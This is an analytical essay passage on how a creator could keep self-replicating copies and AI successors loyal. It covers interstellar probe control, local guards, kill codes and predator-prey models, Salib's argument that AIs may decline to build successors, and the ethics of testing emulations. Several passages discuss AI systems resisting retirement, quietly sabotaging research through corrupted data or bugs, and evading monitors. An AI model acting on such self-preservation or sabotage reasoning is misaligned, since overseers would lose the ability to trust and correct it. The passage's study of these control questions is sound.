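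Staying dominant also costs money, but Forethought expects the expense to be manageable. In 2022, renting processors with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, so assigning one AI guard to each person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. The price of computing has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After another decade at those rates, each guard would cost between $290 and $15,000 a year. More capable AI systems are harder to guard, so the institution might have to stay at the forefront of AI or ban AI better than its own.

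A creator with rivals is in a much weaker position. Suppose two creators start equal, and the careful one's economy grows by 8% a year while the careless one's grows by 10%. After a century, the careless one's economy is more than six times as large. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to double every few weeks, which would leave far less time to respond. If the careless creator doubles its resources every four weeks and the careful one every five, the same sixfold gap opens within a year.

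Carelessness is also risky. If the careless creator has a 2% chance each year of losing control of its copies, it has only a 13% chance of lasting a century. Waiting for a single careless rival to fail would therefore usually work, but a careful creator with 50 such rivals should expect six or seven to survive, each six times its size. It may also face the copies that overthrew the others.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Digital minds need not age or die, and their rulers could monitor them closely, but another society could still attack. If competition continued, he would expect the most ambitious, hardest-working and most aggressive beings to end up populating most of the galaxy. Such beings could be loyal to a creator only if loyalty barely reduced their ability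 to compete.

Karnofsky also gives reasons why the competition might end. The first society to automate research could gain a lead equivalent to several centuries within months. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit to staying out of each other's territory. Or settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack, so a slower-growing society could survive next to a faster one. He adds that a society has many chances to make its arrangements permanent and needs to succeed only once. A creator might therefore tolerate weak safeguards while it has rivals and tighten them when the rivalry ends, if its copies are still loyal enough to accept the change.

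## Controlling copies across interstellar distances

If a creator orders a copy 100 light years away to tighten its safeguards, the order takes a century to arrive, and the creator waits another century to learn whether the copy obeyed. No signal travels faster than light, so better technology won't shorten the wait. If the copy is on the far side of the galaxy, the order and reply could take about 200,000 years in total.

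Signals take years to travel between stars, so a safeguard that makes the copy wait for its creator's answer is of little use for urgent decisions. For those decisions, the creator can only send a substitute for that answer along with the copy.

| Safeguard near the creator | Substitute that travels with the copy | New weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Permission for each new machine | A built-in limit on reproduction | The creator can't adjust it quickly |
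| One central interpreter of the goal | A stored interpreter in every colony | Interpreters that learn different facts may rule differently |
| Prompt punishment by the creator | A local guard | The guard may become disloyal |

Forethought favours central rulings for complicated goals, but only where the light-speed communication delay is short enough. An institution that only wants to outlive the Earth could settle a few neighbouring star systems, where the delay is a few years, but one that spreads across the galaxy has to rely on what its copies carry with them.

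### How Barlow's probes would take orders

Barlow designed his scheme to keep as much central control as possible. His probes fly at 1% of the speed of light in hops of up to 100 light years, and each new colony spends 1,000 years building a factory before it sends out more probes. A hop therefore takes up to 11,000 years, and 1,000 hops take up to about 11 million. Each colony reports to the colony that founded it and receives updated instructions from it, so orders from Earth pass outward from colony to colony.

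Messages travel 100 times as fast as the probes, so the delay weakens control less than it might seem to. A colony can exchange messages with its parent five times while it builds its factory. The creator could even require every new generation to wait for approval from Earth. A colony *n* hops away would wait 200*n* years for an answer, and the waits would add up to about 100 million years over 1,000 hops. Exploring the galaxy would then take about ten times as long, which a patient creator without rivals might accept.

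Barlow's own rule is less strict. Every 100 years, the colonies nearest Earth request permission to continue. If 1,000 years pass without approval, they send an order down the chain to build no more self-replicating probes. If the frontier is 50,000 light years away when they send it, the order catches up about 50,500 years later, after the frontier has advanced by less than 500 light years.

However, the order has to pass through about 500 colonies. If each has a 0.1% chance of failing to pass it on, an order sent by a single route has only a 61% chance of arriving. Using several routes would improve the odds. A creator could also forbid reproduction by default and allow it only while signed permission keeps arriving from Earth. A break in the chain would then stop loyal colonies beyond it from reproducing, but disloyal ones could reproduce anyway.

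Barlow also limits which machines can reproduce. Once the probes have explored the first million or so star systems, each colony that continues the expansion sends out only about ten full probes. For the other nearby stars, it uses probes that take fewer resources to build. These can explore and report but can't build a factory, and they eventually run out of fuel. Barlow estimates that this reduces full replications from about 400 billion to 400 million. At a failure rate of one in a million, the creator should then expect about 400 new disloyal colonies instead of 400,000.

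He suggests further limits, embedded deep in the software, on how many probes a factory can make and how many generations can follow. A limit on generations is weak by itself. It must allow the roughly 1,000 generations needed to cross the galaxy, but if every factory builds ten full probes, a single machine can have a trillion descendants after only 12 generations. The creator could also restrict each factory to building probes for a fixed list of stars farther from home.

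In Barlow's scheme, a probe that finds complex life must still wait for instructions from Earth before it sends out more probes, even if the answer takes 100,000 years. Barlow would like to send software updates too, but warns that colonies able to receive them would be more vulnerable to mutations and computer viruses. He doesn't model mutation, relying instead on the argument that engineers could make it rare enough.

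### Probes that prey on other probes

Barlow takes that argument from Keith Wiley, who made it in reply to Sagan and Newman. Wiley also responded to Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand, who suggested in 2005 that some probes would mutate into predators and consume the rest, since other probes are a convenient supply of refined metal and finished parts. The survivors might then spend their time hunting and escaping in one part of the galaxy instead of exploring the rest.

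In *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, Wiley replies that predator probes could not catch most of their prey. Probes spread outward from home at full speed, and one can hardly chase another between stars. Predators have to stop and reproduce too. If a predator appears east of the home star, the probes heading west will reach the edge of the galaxy before it can catch them.

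The predators can still block the way on their own side, leaving a "shadow" of unexplored stars beyond them. If enough appear all around the home star, they can enclose the original probes. Wiley also accepts that in a finite galaxy, perfectly lethal predators would eventually destroy defenceless prey, but he thinks good engineering would make such mutations rare.

His geometry is less favorable to a creator who needs to catch disloyal copies. If a disloyal line begins at the frontier and keeps moving outward at full speed, police that travel at the same speed will never catch it.

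Wiley also expects advanced probes to be at least as intelligent as people, and to notice when one of their offspring is dangerously abnormal. He argues that if we can't imagine brilliant and wise human explorers turning into a cancer that consumes the galaxy, we shouldn't expect it of equally capable machines. This is a fair answer to the fear of mindless multiplication, but it doesn't show that probes would stay loyal, since wise people in distant colonies have often decided to govern themselves.

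In the same paper, Wiley calls it absurd to assume that colonies would never change their minds about whether to expand. In a simulation, he let colonies that had stopped expanding occasionally start again, and found that expansion would eventually reach every star. An order to stop would fail in the same way if even a few colonies later reconsidered it.

#### Two models with opposite results

Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, simulated both kinds of probe on a network of 500 stars. He used the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of how the numbers of predators and their prey change over time. Let *x* be the number of ordinary probes around a star and *y* the number of predators, both in thousands. Leaving out travel between stars, the rates of change are

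- ordinary probes: *bx*(1 − *x*/*K*) − *dxy*
- predators: *exy* − *my*

Here *b* is the birth rate of ordinary probes, *K* is the number that local resources can support, and *d* measures how fast predators destroy them. Predators turn prey into offspring at a rate set by *e* and die at rate *m*.

The predators stop multiplying when *x* equals *m*/*e*, which is 1 in Forgan's main example. Each star therefore settles at about 1,000 ordinary probes and 430 predators, although it could support 20,000 ordinary probes. The numbers first rise and fall over a period of about nine million years. If conditions differ from star to star, the numbers keep fluctuating.

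Forgan tested whether predator probes could explain why we see no alien probes, and concluded that they couldn't because too many ordinary probes would survive. Losing 95% of its probes would be a serious setback for a creator, but the loyal population would persist. However, his simulation doesn't include mutation. The predators are present from the start, and they starve when they run out of other probes to consume.

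In *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, Chen, Ni and Ong (2022) think a probe that mutated into a predator would probably still be able to mine asteroids. They add this ability to their equations and let a small, constant share of the original probes mutate. In their example, the predators increase even with nothing to hunt, and once their number passes a fixed level, the original probes decline until they die out. The originals also die out if the mutation happens only once, so making mutation rarer would delay their extinction but wouldn't prevent it once a mutation had succeeded.

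| Study | What it assumes about mutation | What happens to the original probes |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | Engineers can make it rare enough | They explore the galaxy |
| Wiley | Rare predators appear at scattered points | Most outrun the predators |
| Forgan | None occurs, but predators exist from the start | They survive in reduced numbers |
| Chen and colleagues | It happens at a constant rate, or once | They die out |

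Forgan disagrees with Chen's group mainly about what the predators can eat, and the group has the better assumption for a machine built to live off asteroids. But the group's model treats all the probes as one mixed population, so no probe can escape by staying ahead, as Wiley's probes can. It also assumes that the original probes lose more than they gain from encounters with predators, which a creator might reverse by arming its probes well enough.

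Chen and colleagues also advise against adding a "kill" code that disables any probe that has mutated too far to recognise the others as its own kind. The code would link two systems, recognising other probes and gathering resources. A single mutation might then damage both and produce a predator that can feed only on the original probes. The total number of probes would stop growing exponentially.

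This is good advice for someone who wants as many probes as possible, of any kind. A creator who wants loyal probes should probably do the opposite, since predators that depend on their prey can't replace it. In one of the paper's examples, predators of this kind also break down very quickly, and the populations settle at about 24,000 original probes for each predator. The creator would still have to weigh this against the risk that the kill code makes predators more likely to arise.

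### Competition at the frontier

Disloyal copies can take over without attacking anyone if they reach new stars first. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models colonists who land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" to found further colonies. Nobody enforces property rights, so a star goes to whoever arrives first. Given enough time, the colonists at the leading edge will be those who sustain the highest average speed.

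Suppose that a colony launches 1,000 seeds and two of them survive to found colonies. Its descendants could accept only one surviving seed in order to spread faster, for example by launching sooner with fewer resources or by flying farther at greater risk. Some line of colonists will do this and pull ahead. Lines can keep gaining speed this way until an average of one seed per colony survives, because any line that went faster would die out.

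Hanson finds that better protection for the seeds then becomes extremely valuable. If one ordinary seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving the rate of loss raises survival to one in a million, and halving it again raises survival to one in a thousand. Colonists would give up almost anything for that protection and would have little left for other purposes. Those who fall behind the frontier hurry to catch up and leave vast resources unused.

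In such a world, a colony that set aside resources to serve a distant creator would lose its place at the frontier. But Hanson's result holds only if the colonists' values vary or can change, colonies are free to act on them, and the process runs for long enough. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) wrote that the colonists' character will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate. Genes coordinate within a body and animals within a tribe, but both compete on larger scales.

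Forethought rejects the first of these conditions for a lineage with stable goals. It argues that enough error correction can overcome the distances and time involved, and cites Shulman for a similar point. If every expedition keeps the original goal, selection has no differences in loyalty to act on, however fierce the competition. The dispute is therefore about how many disloyal lines arise and how far each one spreads.

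#### If loyalty makes each hop 1% slower

If keeping copies loyal adds 1% to the time each hop takes, the delay is 110 years per hop on Barlow's figures. A colony would lose more time than that by stopping work once to wait for an answer from its parent.

If a loyal lineage and a disloyal one leave the same star in opposite directions, the loyal lineage's handicap hardly matters. By the time the disloyal probes have travelled 100,000 light years, the loyal ones have travelled about 99,000.

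It matters more if both kinds share a frontier, because the faster probes can also spread sideways. Let the loyal frontier advance at speed 1 and the disloyal probes travel at speed 1.01. A disloyal probe can keep level with the frontier and still have some speed left over. By Pythagoras's theorem, its sideways speed is

√(1.01² − 1²) ≈ 0.14.

An advantage of only 1% therefore lets the disloyal region widen on each side at 14% of the speed of the expansion. The frontier is getting longer too, which limits the effect. If the galaxy is a flat disc and the first arrival keeps each star, a disloyal line that begins at distance *r*₀ from home covers an angle of

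2 × 0.14 × ln(*r*/*r*₀)

radians by the time the frontier is at distance *r*.

| Distance from home where the disloyal line begins | Its share of the frontier at 50,000 light years |
|---|---|
| 100 light years | 28% |
| 1,000 light years | 18% |
| 10,000 light years | 7% |

A single disloyal line would surround the loyal colonies only after the frontier had grown about four billion times larger, and the reachable universe isn't that large. However, a dozen evenly spaced disloyal lines that began at 10,000 light years would hold almost 90% of the frontier at 50,000 light years. With a handicap of 1%, Forethought's conclusion holds if disloyal lines are very rare, and Hanson's is a good approximation if they are common.

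The creator can also make the handicap much smaller by postponing its own projects. Loyal colonists could spread as fast as anyone else and start working for the creator only when no unclaimed stars remained within reach. Until then, loyalty would require little more than storing their instructions. If storing these slowed the colonists by one part in a trillion, a disloyal line that began 100 light years from home would end up with only about three millionths of the frontier.

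Postponement makes loyalty very hard to check, though. For thousands of generations, a loyal colony would behave exactly like a disloyal one, and the creator would find out which it had only when work was due to start. The colony also couldn't spend much time testing its offspring, holding votes or waiting for supervisors, because each would slow it down. The creator would have to rely almost entirely on getting the design right before the first launch.

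A creator with no rivals can avoid the race. Forethought notes that a dominant institution might need to prevent unauthorised departures, because anyone who left could build a civilisation strong enough to threaten it. The danger would probably end once the institution's own probes held every star within reach. The first wave of probes therefore needs to be loyal and to launch early, and extra years of testing are safest while nobody else can leave.

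### When separated branches meet again

Loyal colonies can conflict even if none of them has changed its goal. Suppose two branches of the library's lineage meet after a million years apart. One has scanned its books and recycled the paper, and the other regards this as destroying books. Forethought suggests that the creator could prepare for such meetings by giving every branch rules for settling any differences, which each branch would store perfectly.

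Forethought doesn't say what the rules would be, but they could rely on the stored interpreter. Both branches could start it from its original saved state, present their cases, and accept its ruling. If several copies of the interpreter disagreed, a final rule might let each branch keep the stars it already held.

To trust this process, each branch has to know that the other has the original interpreter and will obey it. The branches can easily check that their interpreters match by comparing files, but checking that the other will obey is as hard as any other test of loyalty. A disloyal branch could produce a perfect copy of the interpreter, argue its case and ignore the ruling if it lost. Rules fixed in advance can prevent wars between loyal branches, but a loyal branch still needs some defence against disloyal ones.

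### Rewards and threats

In chapter 6 of *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark discusses what a creator could do about a colony that no longer wants to obey. He considers rewards for cooperation and threats delivered by a local guard.

Information is the most practical reward to send, because it travels at the speed of light and weighs nothing. The home system might have far more computing power than a young colony and could send it new designs as long as the colony kept sending reports. But if a colony 100 light years away changed its behaviour, the creator's response would reach it at least 200 years later. The reward would also lose its value as the colony learned to make its own discoveries.

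Carrying out a threat from home takes even longer. News of a rebellion takes 100 years to reach the creator, and a force travelling at the speed of Barlow's probes takes another 10,000 to arrive. Meanwhile, the colony could arm itself or spread to other stars. A guard stationed in the colony can act within hours.

The guard doesn't have to be infallible. Suppose a colony would be 50% better off if it disobeyed, but would lose everything if the guard caught it. Disobedience is worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught is below one in three. Like any threat, this works only on a copy that wants something for itself and expects the guard to act.

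#### Torres on deterrence between settlements

The philosopher Émile Torres argued in 2018 that distant settlements could not keep the peace by threatening each other. Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory, and concludes in Nautilus that colonising space could make human annihilation more likely. According to *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), an essay about the argument, Torres thinks the prospect of catastrophic war is so serious that the longer we delay colonisation, the better.

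Distance weakens deterrence. A settlement sees a neighbour 100 light years away as it was a century ago. If the neighbour launches a weapon at 99% of the speed of light, the light from the launch arrives only about a year before the weapon does. The victim may not survive to retaliate, and its allies may not know whom to blame, so each side has a reason to strike first. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery reaches a similar conclusion about civilisations that know nothing of each other's behaviour. If they meet only once, so that neither can build trust or punish betrayal later, simple game theory favours destroying the other.

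*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, accepts that any discussion of humanity's future in space should include suffering on a vast scale. But it calls this picture of a war of all against all largely flawed, and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent future human flourishing.

For a single creator's lineage, the argument depends on whether the settlements still share a goal. Two colonies that both want to preserve the library have nothing to gain from destroying each other. But neither can be sure from 100 light years away that the other is still loyal, so one might attack to protect the books because it wrongly suspects the other of having changed. Each could reduce this risk by hosting some of the other's guards, who would report home regularly, though their reports would take a century to arrive.

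Slower probes make copies easier to control. If a disloyal colony launches self-replicating probes at 1% of the speed of light, a neighbour 100 light years away sees the launch about 9,900 years before they arrive, which gives it plenty of time to prepare and to warn colonies farther away. A creator who cares about control should therefore prefer slow probes, although the competition Hanson describes favours fast ones.

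### Who guards the guard?

The guard is also a copy, and it has to stay loyal for as long as the colony does. It doesn't need to design factories or understand alien geology, though, so the creator can forbid it to learn and reset it often. Its task can also be simple enough to check, such as counting launches and comparing each new probe's software with a signed original. But a guard that never learns may fail to recognise a new kind of disobedience from a colony that has been learning for 1,000 years.

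Each new colony needs a guard too, but the only factory that can build one belongs to the colony the guard is meant to watch. A disloyal colony could build a guard that detects nothing. One answer is to have the existing guard inspect the colony's offspring and the colony inspect the new guard, and to allow a launch only if both approve.

Suppose that colonies and guards each fail once in a million replications, and that either one notices and repairs a failure in the other before the next launch. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a trillion replications. Over the 400 million replications in Barlow's reduced plan, the expected number of double failures is 0.0004. But if one fault in 1,000 affects both, perhaps because they use the same chips, the expected number rises to about 0.4. The guards therefore need a separate design from the colonies.

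Adding a second guard to watch the first also makes an undetected failure less likely if the two have different faults, but nobody checks the last guard. Having the colony and the guard inspect each other solves this problem but gives them a chance to conspire. If both have learned the same persuasive argument against the creator, each will approve the other.

An armed guard can also make mistakes. Suppose it has a one in 10,000 chance each century of wrongly concluding that its colony is disloyal. Over the 1,000 years it takes to build a factory, the risk is about 0.1%. Across 400 million colonies, guards with orders to destroy disloyal colonies would destroy about 400,000 loyal ones, compared with the 400 new disloyal ones the creator originally expected.

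It is much safer for the guard to lock the launch equipment and call for a second opinion than to destroy the colony. A wrongly accused colony would lose a few centuries while its parent reviewed the evidence, and the network could send probes from elsewhere to cover its stars. The lock has to withstand a colony that has centuries to work on it. If the guard can't be sure it will, it has to choose between destroying a colony that may be innocent and letting a disloyal one reach the frontier, where nobody may ever catch it.

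## Deciding whether to make the copy at all

A creator that makes no copy doesn't need guards, permits or resets, but it has to do all the work itself. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that a capable system would usually have good reason not to improve itself or build a better successor. Most writers on the danger from AI assume it would do so as soon as it could.

People who fear advanced AI usually give three arguments. A system can be very capable whatever its goal is. Almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. And *alignment*, giving a capable system the goals its maker intends, is hard. Salib points out that these arguments also apply when the maker is an AI. An AI that builds a more capable AI could lose everything to it, just as people could.

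### Successors, retraining and exact copies

In Salib's example, a machine that makes paper clips builds a stronger machine to collect steel, and the new machine starts dismantling the computers its maker runs on. Giving the new machine the same objective may not help. If the objective is self-referential, meaning that each machine counts only the clips it makes itself, the two machines compete for metal.

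The maker could instead connect both machines to a single score, so that a clip made by either counts for both. Or it could retrain itself and become the successor, leaving no second machine to compete with. Salib thinks both plans fail because of goal misgeneralization. A machine rewarded in training for making clips may have come to value bending metal, much as the agent in the maze came to value keys. After more training, its successor may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor scores higher, but the first machine wanted metal bent and would see it as a dangerous failure.

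The maker can't simply give the copy its real goal, because that goal is spread across billions of weights. To find it, the maker would have to solve the same interpretability problem that human researchers face.

Exact copying avoids this difficulty, since a copy inherits the goal even if nobody can read it. Salib has two doubts about it. Large groups such as companies and governments often do things that few of their members want, and he expects most learned goals to be self-referential, because training usually rewards a machine only for what it does itself. He regards keeping the same software and building faster hardware as relatively low-risk for the machine, though it might need a chip factory, which people could notice, and running much faster might change its priorities.

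The argument is therefore strong against training a new mind but much weaker against copying or speeding up an existing one. That leaves a large gap, since Salib himself warns that millions of cooperating human-level systems could amount to a superintelligence.

### Which ability comes first

Whether a machine holds back also depends on what it understands. Salib considers three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the improved version. These abilities can arise in six different orders.

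| Order in which the abilities arise | What the machine does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, awareness, alignment | Improves at first, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improvement, alignment, awareness | Improves without a pause | High |
| Awareness, improvement, alignment | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Awareness, alignment, improvement | Waits until it can do both | Low |
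| Alignment, awareness, improvement | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, improvement, awareness | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects machines to recognize the risk first, then become able to improve themselves, and only then learn to align the improved versions, because each ability seems to require the one before it and something more. To see the risk, a machine has to know that it has goals and that a better machine might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it also needs expertise in machine learning. Aligned successors are apparently rare among capable ones, so a machine trying to build one will probably first find many ways to build capable successors that aren't aligned. Human abilities follow the same pattern. Most people understand the risk well enough to follow a film about rebellious machines, a few can advance the state of the art in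 AI, and nobody has solved alignment.

He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a while once AI systems reach roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". The systems would be clever enough to see the danger but not to remove it. People would then have a chance to solve alignment first.

Salib is less worried about the dangerous-looking orders than the table suggests. They are likely only if alignment is easier than he thinks, and in that case people should be able to align AI systems too. Even then, people would have to use the solution to alignment before someone built a machine that didn't share their goals.

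### Gans's jungle

The economist Gans had reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). The paper uses a model called a jungle economy, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. A machine that makes paper clips starts with no strength but has a reason to gain it, because strength would let it get more metal.

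Gans assumes that a machine can improve itself only by starting other machines with specialised goals, and that gaining power takes a machine specialised in power. But a power-seeking machine would keep whatever it seized and could also take the clip-maker's metal. The clip-maker would then have no clips instead of some, so it never starts such a machine. It will start a research machine, which can't seize anything and which it can cut off from resources. The research machine won't start a power-seeker either, for the same reason. All these machines then have to trade for their resources, and Gans concludes that their existence can't make people worse off.

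Salib admires the model but thinks it depends on two strong assumptions: that an AI can improve only by creating narrower, specialised models, and that it can't solve alignment. Gans considers whether the clip-maker could solve alignment by giving the power-seeker the goal of handing over what it seizes and then stopping. He argues that the power-seeker could never be certain it had enough power or that nobody would need it again, so it would keep itself running and go on using metal. But he accepts that the danger returns if one machine can improve itself and commit its later self to the old goal.

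Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents can do this in theory, but nobody has shown that a trained network can. The assumption about specialists is harder to defend, because retraining a general model can improve many of its skills at once. Salib's argument doesn't depend on that assumption. His machines hold back only until they learn to align their successors, while Gans's do so permanently.

Neither argument restrains a person who wants power. In VoxEU's *AI and the paperclip problem*, Gans says the greater risk is that somebody builds an AI with the goal of acquiring power, and it succeeds.

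### Would a machine really hold back?

A machine that wants the library preserved, no matter who does it, would give way to a better librarian. Salib accepts in a footnote that a creator might welcome a perfectly aligned replacement. The machine would still have reason to object to a successor with a different goal, so indifference to its own survival answers only part of his argument. Simply wanting to carry out instructions answers more of it, because an agent instructed to build a successor would have no goal of its own that the successor could threaten.

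A machine that does fear a change of goal may still risk building a successor. Suppose it expects to save 500,000 books by working alone, while a loyal successor would save 900,000 and a disloyal one none. Building the successor is worthwhile, on average, if the chance of disloyalty is below 44%. Now suppose people are about to retire the machine, so that it can save only 100,000 books. It should then accept any chance of disloyalty below 89%. Salib observes that people tend to stop running obsolete models, and he treats this as a reason for AI systems to obstruct human research. But the prospect of retirement also means that a machine that can't obstruct the research has less to lose by building a risky successor.

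#### When a rival may build first

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses a simple game to ask when a rival's choice should change one's own. Two sides each decide whether to start a process in which AI builds better AI. The side that starts one gains 1, and both sides suffer expected damage *r*.

If both start and the damage adds up, each side loses 2*r*. By starting, a side then gains 1 and loses *r*, whatever the other does. If *r* is 0.75, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both start and end up at −0.5, although they would have had 0 if neither had started. If *r* is 1.5, starting is a mistake even for a selfish player.

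The game changes if the danger is shared, so that either every such process is disastrous or none is. A second process then adds no risk. When *r* is 1.5, one side's results are as follows.

| | The other side starts | The other side refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Refrain | −1.5 | 0 |

Each side should now do whatever the other does. Conitzer compares the players to neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them is lighting candles anyway, the other loses nothing more by doing the same, but both would be better off if neither did. He thinks the real situation is probably somewhere between the two games.

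An AI deciding whether to build a successor could face either game, and Salib thinks AI systems would find it easier than people to agree not to build one. They might show each other their code, and exact copies could predict each other's choices. The first systems able to improve themselves would also be few, though that may not last long if companies run many copies of each model.

#### Who makes the decision

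An AI may also have no say in whether it is copied. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research its model Claude does, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude worked at AL4 on 26% of the research in August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it wasn't fully autonomous in any area. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

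OpenAI announced that month that it had an automated research intern. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes it as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI says people at the company still set the priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems".

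These reports count against the idea that AI systems are openly and generally refusing to build their successors, since systems that can explain the risk argument are doing a growing share of that work. The reports fit Salib's ranking of the three abilities well enough, because skill at AI research is growing while alignment remains unsolved. But they don't settle his prediction, which concerns systems that have lasting goals and can choose. An assistant that writes part of a training program has not decided that the new model should exist, and it may have no goal that the new model could threaten.

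The figures would also fail to show quiet resistance. Salib suggests that AI systems opposed to a project could corrupt its data or add bugs to its code. A system doing this could still be counted as leading a quarter of the work. Anthropic's monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than one billion agent decisions it checked in August, but an agent can trigger a block through an ordinary mistake. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that companies have no standard way of measuring such work, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is also risky.

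In a smaller test, Conitzer asked an AI to train the largest language model it could and then improve it. The AI did both without further help, but the new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, so it posed no threat. A better experiment would give a system a known goal, offer it the chance to train a stronger successor, and vary whether the successor would share that goal. If the system declined only when the goals differed, that would support Salib's argument.

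### Safety measures that may wrong the copy

A creator confident that it can make a loyal copy still has to consider how it would be treating that copy. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) argue that if an AI system matters morally, the ordinary ways of making it safe are liable to wrong it. They imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company lets her think she has escaped, offers her fake chances to copy herself or destroy her enemies, and erases her memory and adjusts her mind whenever she chooses badly. She experiences about ten million subjective years before a limited release, and her copies experience about ten billion more before the full release.

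Bradley and Saad find ten kinds of wrong in this story. Several of them correspond to safeguards a creator of loyal copies would want to use.

Emma has done nothing wrong, yet the company keeps her in a secure laboratory and stops her when she tries to leave. Giving her more freedom inside the laboratory doesn't help much, because it is wrong to imprison an innocent person, even in a comfortable prison.

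To test Emma's loyalty, the company has to deceive her about where she is, because a mind that knows it is being watched can pretend to be loyal. A better test requires more thorough deception. The company also reads her thoughts without her consent and deletes the beliefs it dislikes, including the belief that people shouldn't dominate AI systems.

The company deletes many versions of Emma, each of them plausibly a separate person. It can't easily plead self-defence, because some versions were too confused to threaten anyone and the company created the others knowing that they might be dangerous. Saving them instead would only postpone the problem unless somebody guaranteed that nobody would ever erase the files.

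The company might answer that Emma's life is good overall and that she would never have existed without the tests. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's reply that supporting a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to steal $1,000 from her. A happy life for the final version also can't compensate the earlier versions, who are gone. The company might also say that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad object that if every company reasoned this way, their fear of each other would create the race they were afraid of.

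All this depends on whether the copy has interests. Bradley and Saad think it unreasonable to put the chance that Emma's interests are comparable to a human being's below 1%, and they argue that some successors of today's AI systems will also deserve consideration. Suppose a creator makes a million copies, each with a 1% chance of mattering as much as a person. The expected number of people harmed is 10,000. But the copies share a design, so either all of them matter that much or none do. The creator is therefore taking a 1% chance of harming a million people and a 99% chance of harming nobody, and few people would accept those odds in air travel.

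Emma's case is also unusually bad because nobody existed beforehand who could agree to any of it. An emulation of a single volunteer would remember agreeing. The volunteer could accept in advance that some tests would be secret, as patients in medical trials accept that they may receive a placebo. This weakens the objection that the tests are deceptive, though an emulation that changed its mind during them would need a way to withdraw.

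### Made to enjoy serving

Perhaps the creator can avoid wronging the copy by making it want to serve. According to Bradley and Saad, Steve Petersen defends this idea with an imaginary machine, the Person-o-matic, which can make a person to any specification. He argues that it is permissible to make people who want above all to serve us. Forced service is wrong largely because it overrides what the servant wants. A being that wants to serve from its first moment loses nothing it would have preferred, and its maker didn't suppress another character to create it.

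Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza test this intuition with Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft whose makers give it a longing to dive into the sun and send back what it finds. It knows they designed it this way and approves. It dies in ecstasy, believing the mission expresses its deepest values.

Bradley and Saad object that no Person-o-matic exists and that a creator training a mind can't give it the right values at the start. It has to shape them step by step, using the tests and corrections that the finished mind's enthusiasm was meant to excuse. They also argue that the finished mind's consent comes too late, because the treatment itself produced that consent, and that the consent isn't informed if the training relied on deception.

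This objection applies to the first willing servant more than to its copies. Every exact copy of that servant starts life willing, much as if it had come out of the Person-o-matic. A creator who already has a willing servant, perhaps because somebody volunteered, therefore doesn't wrong any new trainees by copying it. But making more contented copies can't make up for what earlier versions went through.

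Another objection concerns self-respect. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that if Sun Probe's mission were trivial enough, its willingness to die would show that it valued itself too little, and making it would be wrong. A librarian who would die to save the last copy of a great poem may be admirable, but one designed to die for a parking receipt is not, however happy it is. The objection limits which tasks a creator can justify, but it doesn't rule out engineered service in general.

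A person should be able to reflect on their values and change them, and this is the most serious difficulty for a creator who wants permanent loyalty. A copy that can do this may stop wanting to serve, but if it can't, its satisfaction is poor evidence that the arrangement is fair. Emma's makers protect her loyalty by giving her an aversion to examining her own values, which is one of the worst things they do to her.

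A creator could instead accept losing some copies. It could let the copy think over its position with good information, save it only if it still wants the work, and allow every later copy to reconsider and retire. If 2% of copies retired each year, the creator could replace them from the saved version. This is workable for copies that are close to home and can't reproduce, but in a self-replicating lineage, the copies that change their minds can have descendants of their own.

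### Alternatives to a permanently loyal copy

Refusing to make a copy is reasonable when a single disloyal copy could do unacceptable harm and the creator can't show that failure is rare enough. It is also reasonable when the copy may be a person and the creator knows no ethical way to test it. A creator that waits can still make the copy later, but it can't recall a probe that no longer responds to commands. Bradley and Saad suggest a worldwide moratorium on more advanced systems until people know how to make them safe and treat them well, though they admit that this may be unrealistic. Refusal is hardest to justify for a creator that will soon die or wear out, since its project would end with it.

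A copy that can't reproduce suits a job of known size within reach of the creator's own factory, because a disloyal worker can't multiply. Leaving out the equipment for reproduction interferes less with the copy's mind than giving it an aversion to copying itself, as Emma's makers do with her.

A short-lived copy suits a task like translating a catalogue, which takes hours and teaches the translator little that the next one needs. If the copy is a program without interests, the creator can delete it afterwards with a clear conscience. If it may be a person, the creator needs a volunteer who agreed to the arrangement beforehand and a real place for the copy to retire to. Having to provide for the copy's retirement removes much of the reason for making it short-lived.

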